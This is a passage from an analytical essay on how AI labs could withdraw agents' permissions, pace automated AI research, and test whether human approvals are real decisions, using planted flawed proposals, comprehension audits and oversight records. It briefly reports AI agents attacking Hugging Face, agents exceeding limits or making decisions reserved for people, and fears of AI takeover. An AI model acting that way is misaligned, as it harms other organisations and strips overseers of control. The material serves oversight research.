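California never restored the driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company lost heavily, but passengers could take another taxi. The permits were easy to withdraw because the regulators did not depend on the service.

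The US government moved even faster in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to shut off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on national security grounds. iAfrica reports that the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, while saying the government was wrong. Customers still had Anthropic's other models, and both banned models were in use again by the end of August.

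| What stopped | Who decided | What people could use instead | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's driverless taxis, 2023 | California regulators | Other taxis | Permits never restored |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | President and Pentagon | Other companies' models | Replaced by October |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | Older Claude models | Back in use by the end of August |
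| Some OpenAI training, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Smaller training runs | Mostly a two-week pause, but the largest run was still on hold in late August |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, July 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing, for a short pause | Resumed with new safeguards |
| Live internet in Anthropic's evaluations, October 2026 | Anthropic | Tests without the live web | No restoration announced |

These cases show that an AI system can be withdrawn after people come to rely on it, but in each one people had a substitute or the pause was short. No lab is known to have given a large share of its research back to people for months, so whether a lab could do that remains untested.

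### Remedies

A lab can make withdrawal easier by granting several narrow permissions instead of one broad one. The hypothetical lab might give its agents separate permissions to launch experiments, merge code and access the internet, then withdraw internet access while keeping the other two. This remedy has the best record. California let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver, the FDA ended Avastin's approval only for breast cancer, and Anthropic brought back its training environments in stages.

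Withdrawing only some authorizations requires a lab to know where its agents are. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon chose to remove Claude everywhere, and that the appeals court accepted this because a "granular inquiry" into each contractor's uses would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. A lab that hasn't kept a list of its permissions will likewise have to choose between withdrawing all of them and withdrawing none.

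A lab could measure how much it depends on its AI agents by rehearsing their withdrawal. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. No AI company appears to have published the results of a similar test on its own research. The invented lab could take one team's agents away for two working days in each 90-day term, about 3% of the team's time, and record which work stopped, which slowed, and which nobody knew how to do. Two days wouldn't show how people cope with a long absence, but they would expose the worst gaps while somebody still remembers how to fill them.

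Preserving skill is slower and more expensive. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it had found that constant autopilot use could weaken their ability to recover the aircraft. For AI research, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and the people responsible explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on such a test.

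An audit like this would help people take over the agents' code, but understanding a system is much less work than building the next one. No amount of training would let a lab's staff match the output of tens of thousands of agents. Staff who had kept their skills could continue the most important research after a withdrawal, but the lab would have to decide in advance which research that is.

A wind-down period gives people time to adjust, but the danger remains until it ends. The Pentagon's 180 days were tolerable if the concern was that Anthropic might one day restrict the software, but would make no sense for agents caught attacking another company. The invented lab could stop its agents immediately after a serious incident. In other cases, it could halve an expired compute budget every two weeks, from 10,000 GPU-hours to 5,000 and then 2,500, with a fixed date for reaching zero. Nobody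 seems to have tried this with research agents. The lab would also need to stop teams from using the wind-down to argue for a renewal.

The remaining option is to give the power to an outside body that loses nothing if the work stops. California's regulators acted against Cruise faster than its parent company, General Motors, probably would have. But such a body may stop the work too readily, or threaten to stop it in order to get something else. Dissenting in the Anthropic case, Judge Henderson warned that the company's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. An outside body would therefore need published criteria, a duty to give reasons and an appeal process that finishes before the lab has to reorganise around the decision.

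No outside body yet has the power to withdraw an authorization for research inside AI labs as such, although Amodei's proposed legislation would give testers the right to block internal training. A regulator that covered all the leading companies could suspend the same authorization at each of them on the same day, which would remove their fear of falling behind domestic rivals. No company can do that by changing its own procedures.

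## What researchers, company staff and critics expect of such devices

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to prepare for that kind of joint restraint. Their letter, interviews with researchers, and the arguments of campaigners and critics are evidence of what informed people expect. Few of these people discuss expiring permissions directly, but most have views on whether AI research should need approval before it goes further.

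### Twenty-five researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry. Twenty ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, most commonly because faster progress would bring every other danger sooner.

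The 80% figure can't be generalized to all AI researchers. The interviewers invited 182 people. Of the 25 who accepted, seven had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight had links to relevant conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. People who don't take the subject seriously probably declined.

Participants disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them, and even supporters saw problems. A forecaster explained that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could reach it without being able to improve itself. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody can say exactly where it begins. One company researcher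 thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Others worried that a line could be drawn too early, blocking useful work, or too late to be useful.

Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far automation has gone. Another company researcher expected that a threshold set in advance might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" and look "pretty silly" afterwards. Anthropic has since announced that it met its own research threshold, and it has carried on. That fits the prediction, but it is also what we would see if the threshold was well chosen and the company should have stopped.

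A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". NASA's experience with Challenger supports this. A written wind limit stopped one launch attempt, but when engineers warned about the cold hours later, NASA still went ahead with the next attempt.

The counts are approximate. The first author alone developed the categories, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts, including the one on red lines.

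### What the letter's signatories want

Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, shortly after an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face became public. They write that AI research may soon be automated, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control, and that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

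*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories, which had 1,134 names on the first day, nearly a quarter of them anonymous and almost half from Anthropic. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories a few days later. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The estimate uses LinkedIn's staff numbers, which include many people who do no research.

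So the letter does not show what most employees think. It is better evidence of what the companies' leaders think, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. Both companies endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing therefore probably took less courage than protesting against an employer would.

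The signatories left open who would set the pace, what evidence would justify slowing down, and what a company would have to show before speeding up again. The wording fits a wide range of opinions, and a checkpoint that satisfied one signatory might well alarm another. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, can imagine urgently wanting an indefinite international ban. A third OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promises to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

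Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, found the letter too soft. He asked how the stronger oversight it mentions would solve the problem. That is a fair question about any approval procedure, because an approver who spots a danger still needs an alternative to going ahead. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) is more sympathetic to pacing but complains that nobody knows what it means or how to do it.

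### Learning in stages

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for continuing in steps. He writes that nobody could have made good use of a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to have outside evaluators confirm it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, while people still get the benefits, which he believes could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years.

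Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports part of this, because the worst behaviour appeared only after staff had begun using the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants progress to depend on safety. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards are in place across the companies.

Learning in stages works only while a lab can recover from its mistakes. Amodei himself worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. On that timeline, the invented lab would have only two to four renewals of its 90-day permission in which to learn.

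### Limits now

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants limits without waiting for more stages. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) calls on governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have found out how to make it safe. The institute's 2025 open letter applies the same principle to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people endorsed a prohibition "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe.

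This is a default-off rule that puts the burden of proof on developers, but it makes no one responsible for deciding when scientists agree or the public consents. American pathogen researchers have already seen how a suspension can drag on when no body exists to lift it.

Soares compares AI to a bridge. If engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, he argues, the authorities would close it immediately. Those percentages are his summary of expert opinion, and other people would choose different ones. But even the lowest figure might not reassure anyone. Under the approval threshold, a 2% risk is worth taking on average only if the possible loss is less than 49 times the benefit, and the loss Soares has in mind is the destruction of civilisation.

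In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Lifland expects it to take many years to make the risk very small, not the one or two that Amodei hopes for. If so, an honest reviewer would have to refuse every renewal for years. A company that agreed to 90-day permissions expecting most of them to be renewed would be unlikely to accept this.

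Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment. On that view, a review before release comes too late, and a review before internal use might too.

### Delay and who gains from it

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, calls the idea of an approval agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks predicts that models will wait in long queues for approval and that the United States will be handicapped because China will not accept the same constraints. If he is right about China, the delay could erase the more careful country's lead without making AI much safer.

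Other critics suspect that the leading companies would gain from a coordinated slowdown. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree on one, so companies want an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call "a ruse". Hanley and Rao still want safety talks, but under a different structure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. Amodei writes, as reassurance, that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company trying to overtake Anthropic could see that as a threat, because slowing every company equally tends to preserve their current order.

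That objection is stronger against licences and agreements between companies than against a lab's internal permissions, which place no burden on its smaller rivals. Automation without review could also entrench the leaders. In six of the 25 interviews, participants worried that the first organisation to automate AI research would gain a lead that nobody else could close. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models for their own use.

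### Doubts about the acceleration

Elaborate approvals are hard to justify if the feared acceleration is far away. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported doubts about that warning. Field and colleagues cite the AI researcher François Chollet, who has long argued that diminishing returns and other constraints rule out an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In 16 of their own interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, mostly about shortages of computing power or data. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate.

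One company researcher expected AI self-improvement to develop gradually, with no sudden start. In that case, companies and governments would have time to notice problems and fix them with ordinary rules, and requiring approvals would mostly slow down harmless work.

This disagreement also affects how people interpret proposals for pacing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that opponents of the letter want AI to go fast, but the speed they have in mind is slower than what many signatories fear. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the car. Someone who doesn't expect AI progress to accelerate that sharply will think pacing, like a pause, means slowing down.

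The doubters' position has weakened since the interviews. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors, and Anthropic says it has met its threshold. The distinction between ideas and execution has held up better, because the AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn studied contained nothing new to the literature. The doubters can still reasonably argue that the acceleration will level off. That would be a good reason to hesitate over a treaty but a weaker reason for a lab to skip a quarterly review that takes its staff a few days.

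### Can anyone measure a threshold?

In an earlier survey of 51 experts, cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". They could nearly all agree because each expert could decide what "sufficiently" meant, and the later interviews suggest that people disagree about this. Even with Anthropic's fairly exact threshold, well-informed people were unsure whether the company had crossed it.

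An expiring permission avoids part of this problem, because a lab can count days and GPU-hours without defining self-improvement, and a badly chosen limit lasts only until the next renewal. But at each renewal the approvers must still judge whether the agents are safe enough to continue, which raises the same measurement problem. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signatory, would start by requiring companies to disclose more about frontier training, internal use and the pace of progress. People who disagree about where to draw a line could all use that information.

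### Would rivals reciprocate?

Sacks expects China to exploit American restraint, while Lifland thinks a pause would show China that the United States is serious. Neither prediction has been tested, because no government has tried a pause. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's report on self-improvement as requiring well-resourced labs in different countries to slow down under the same conditions, with verification. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could do this verification.

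Anthropic's statements may make China less likely to cooperate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. In November Amodei restated his plan to work with China on safety while keeping export controls. A Chinese official could conclude that this plan would make China's disadvantage permanent.

Amodei has seen less demanding practices spread between companies. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. If the effect is real, expiring permissions might spread the same way, because companies give up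 little by adopting them. They would give up much more by refusing to renew one, and Amodei's account gives no reason to think that rivals would copy such a refusal.

### Can reviewers stay independent?

Amodei compares the embedded evaluators he wants in AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties, a power that an evaluator such as METR lacks. Karpf also doubts that the industry can restrain itself, and notes that Amodei, despite his concern, had not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares.

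Part of Amodei's answer is to ask governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. His later outline for legislation would add compulsory testing and let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He and Brakel disagree about how soon to impose limits but agree about liability. Brakel rejects any legal shield for AI companies, and Amodei writes that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from liability for harm. If courts could still hold companies liable, an approver would have a reason to refuse a dangerous permission even when every reviewer had signed it.

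## How to test whether a sign-off is a real decision

The easiest thing to measure about approvers is how often they approve, but the approval rate is a poor guide to whether they are really deciding. Suppose a lab's approvers see 1,000 proposals in a year, of which 20 are bad. Two different reviewers could both approve 98% of them:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals rejected | 15 | 0 |
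| Good proposals rejected | 5 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Bad proposals approved | 5 | 20 |

The careless reviewer might be rejecting proposals with missing paperwork. If this reviewer got stricter about paperwork and rejected 60 good proposals, the approval rate would fall to 94%. The reviewer would then look tougher than the careful one while still approving every bad proposal.

A second person could re-examine a random 100 of the 980 approved proposals. The sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one bad proposal if the careless reviewer had approved them, and about 42% if the careful one had. One such sample can't reliably tell the two reviewers apart, and the check helps only if the second person recognises bad proposals that the first reviewer missed.

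The share of work that people review can be just as misleading. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in more than 2,000 public repositories, many of them run by AI developers. People reviewed roughly 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, both in early 2024 and from late 2025 to June 2026. But by the later period, their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate. For changes with traceable AI use, the figure was 36%. Fewer comments might mean cleaner code, and open-source projects differ from company labs. Still, a lab that reported only the share of changes people reviewed would have missed the drop.

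### Planting flawed proposals

A lab can measure its approvers' judgment more directly if it already knows which proposals are bad. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how often human approvers reject deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. This rejection rate is one of three disclosures they propose about human authorization. The other two are a list of the decisions a company reserves for people and a description of any case in which an agent made one of those decisions anyway.

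Without the list, nobody knows which signatures to test. Besides large training runs and deployments, it might include shutting down agents, retiring a model, and choosing which version of a model to develop further. The third disclosure depends on the company's ability to notice a breach. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to turn these ideas into a reporting standard, with independent checks on what companies report.

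Three planted proposals would usually be enough to tell the two reviewers apart, because someone who catches 75% of flaws has only a 1.6% chance of missing all three. Finer comparisons need many more planted proposals. If an approver rejected 15 of 20, their true rejection rate could plausibly be between 51% and 91%.

That is a problem for the biggest decisions, because there are so few of them. The two heads of the invented lab renew their agents' compute budget only four times a year, so they would notice 20 extra renewal requests. The lab could combine results from several approvers, or test the heads on smaller decisions and assume that they handle the bigger ones the same way.

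A lab can test whether a sign-off is a real decision by submitting a request with a deliberate flaw and checking whether the approver refuses it. The approver has to be able to find the flaw in the file. For example, a renewal request might include a summary stating that the agents stayed within their limits, with logs attached from week three, when they exceeded them. Someone also has to be ready to cancel the grant if the request is approved. The lab should also report how many sound proposals each approver refused, because an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score on the flawed ones.

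Airport screeners and medical laboratories already face tests like this. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images to measure how often the screeners spot them. American clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results the organisers withhold, or face sanctions.

A good score on such a test may not carry over to real work. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had for years been tested with images of weapons projected onto their screens. Those images test only how well screeners read the screen, while the undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office urged the Transportation Security Administration to collect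 complete testing data and make full use of it.

People also try harder when they know somebody is testing them. In a 1985 study, Hansen, Caudill and Boone had 13 drug-testing laboratories analyse samples disguised as ordinary patients' urine. The laboratories' error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers concluded that laboratories take more care with samples they know are tests.

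Planting too many flaws can also inflate scores. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched simulated baggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A lab that filled the queue with bad proposals would therefore probably overestimate how reliably its approvers catch them in an ordinary week.

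Approvers who know that any proposal might be a planted test have a reason to read them all, and that extra care is useful in itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and relied on it less.

I would not expect planted flaws to reveal everything.

A reviewer may find a flaw and still approve the proposal. Engineers warned about Challenger's O-rings, but the launch went ahead because the managers gave way. Reviewers can easily refuse a proposal planted with a deliberate flaw if nobody important seems to want it, so a lab could plant some just before a major release, when a refusal would seem likely to delay it. The lab could also record real refusals, how long each one delayed the work, and whether anyone later overruled it.

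A planted flaw also wouldn't show whether a recommendation sways approvers when either option is defensible, as in the experiment where analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time. To test for that, a lab could give several approvers the same evidence, recommend one option to some and the opposite to the rest, and see whether their decisions follow the recommendation.

### Comprehension audits

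Some approvers sign bad proposals because they no longer understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 to test for this. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the lab trains its models, and study it without telling the team. They then call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice to cram. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for it, no matter how much of it agents did.

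The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on, how it can fail and how it changed. Staff may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They also have to say if they learned something only after the work was finished, because the audit is about what they understood at the time.

The grade covers five areas. For design, software behaviour and the research process, at least one team member must be able to answer each question adequately. For key findings and the analysis of results, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. The team passes, passes on conditions or fails, with no numerical pass mark, and a single critical gap is enough to fail.

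After a failed audit, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures can cause a unit to lose its authority to release anything. If the audit meeting doesn't take place within the time allowed, the work goes on hold until it does, so that a team can't avoid an audit by being too busy to meet.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which they generated with Claude and then edited. In the first, a team has built a system that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best version of a model. The team explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a run that ends early, the team's leader wrongly says the system excludes it. The code actually fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win.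 Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every code change.

In the second case, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result and sends off the report without finding the cause, because it is due that week for the release process. When questioned, the engineer admits they can't justify leaving out the first result. The team passes the audit because it knows what it did and the error was one of scientific judgment. This rule gives staff less reason to hide mistakes. But it also means a team can pass even when a deadline determined its decision, so an audit can't replace testing whether approvers refuse bad proposals.

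A lab needs more audits when failures are rarer. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the lab needs 90 audits for the same chance.

No lab has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues outline a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Two auditors would grade each team independently, and should agree at least 90% of the time. If they found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. The pilot could check this by putting the same questions to a few capable people who had not worked on the project.

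### Records that a lab could keep all year

Planted proposals and audits sample only a little of the work. Chan and colleagues propose several measures of oversight that a company could collect continuously:

| Measure | What the company records | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey on high-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplied the options, analysis or recommendation, and how people oversaw it | Staff may understate the AI's role |
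| Time tracking | How long researchers spend reviewing AI output | Time is a poor guide to attention |
| Defect retrospectives | Defects in a sample of AI output, by type of human review and time of discovery | Companies may define defects and review differently |
| Permission lists | What agents may do, and with how much human approval | The rules may differ from practice |

The company could build the survey into its approval forms, so that people report whether they adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes and whether AI raised a concern that changed the decision. It would need to check the answers against the agents' logs, since people often don't notice how much an agent has influenced them.

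Time records can sometimes prove that somebody didn't think carefully about a sign-off, but they can't prove that somebody did. If the invented lab's two heads had a 300-page renewal file open for six minutes, they did not read it.

Defect retrospectives come closest to measuring whether review works, and Chan and colleagues expect them to take the most effort. If reviewed changes turn out to have as many serious defects as unreviewed ones, the reviews may be adding little. The lab would have to compare similar changes, because people probably review the riskiest ones most closely.

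A permission list is much easier to keep. A board could compare this quarter's list with the last one to see which approvals had disappeared, which it couldn't learn from an approval rate.

### Who should run the tests

A lab's own staff know best what a convincing flawed proposal looks like, but they may have to test their bosses. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive is one of the two people who make the final decisions on risk. Bodkin and colleagues warn that managers may press internal auditors not to hold up a release. Outside auditors may also go easy on a company if they depend on it for money or access.

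METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, gives an idea of what outsiders can achieve. It examined the pace of research rather than the quality of sign-offs, but people testing sign-offs would face many of the same obstacles. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

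*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR's access was valuable because the public version gave a firmer conclusion than Anthropic had reached in private.

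METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests and redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic said it redacted extensively because the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. It also published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

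Dropping a planned check does more damage than redacting its result, because even the evaluator doesn't know the answer if the check is never run. The parties did this with the planned check on computing power for safety.

An evaluator may also hold back to preserve its access. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot with several companies, that its need for good working relationships affected how readily it contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR has still criticised companies, for example in its review of Anthropic's February risk report.

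Companies should find it easier to publish the results of sign-off tests than details of their research. A rival that reads that a company's approvers rejected 14 of 20 planted proposals learns nothing about training a model. The proposals might have to stay secret. Chan and colleagues also consider the survey on high-stakes decisions highly sensitive because it could reveal strategy. But a low score would be embarrassing, so before anyone knows the score, the company and its testers should agree to publish it.

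The embedded evaluators that Anthropic plans to bring in could plant the proposals with help from one or two insiders who do not report to the people being tested. The evaluators' contract could list every test in advance and let them name any that the company cancelled.

Bodkin and colleagues regard mandatory audits, in which the lab can't choose its auditor, as a strong protection against conflicts of interest. But few organisations have the expertise to do them, and there are only a handful of leading labs to hire those organisations. While audits remain voluntary, an auditor that gives one of those labs a failing result risks losing much of its business.
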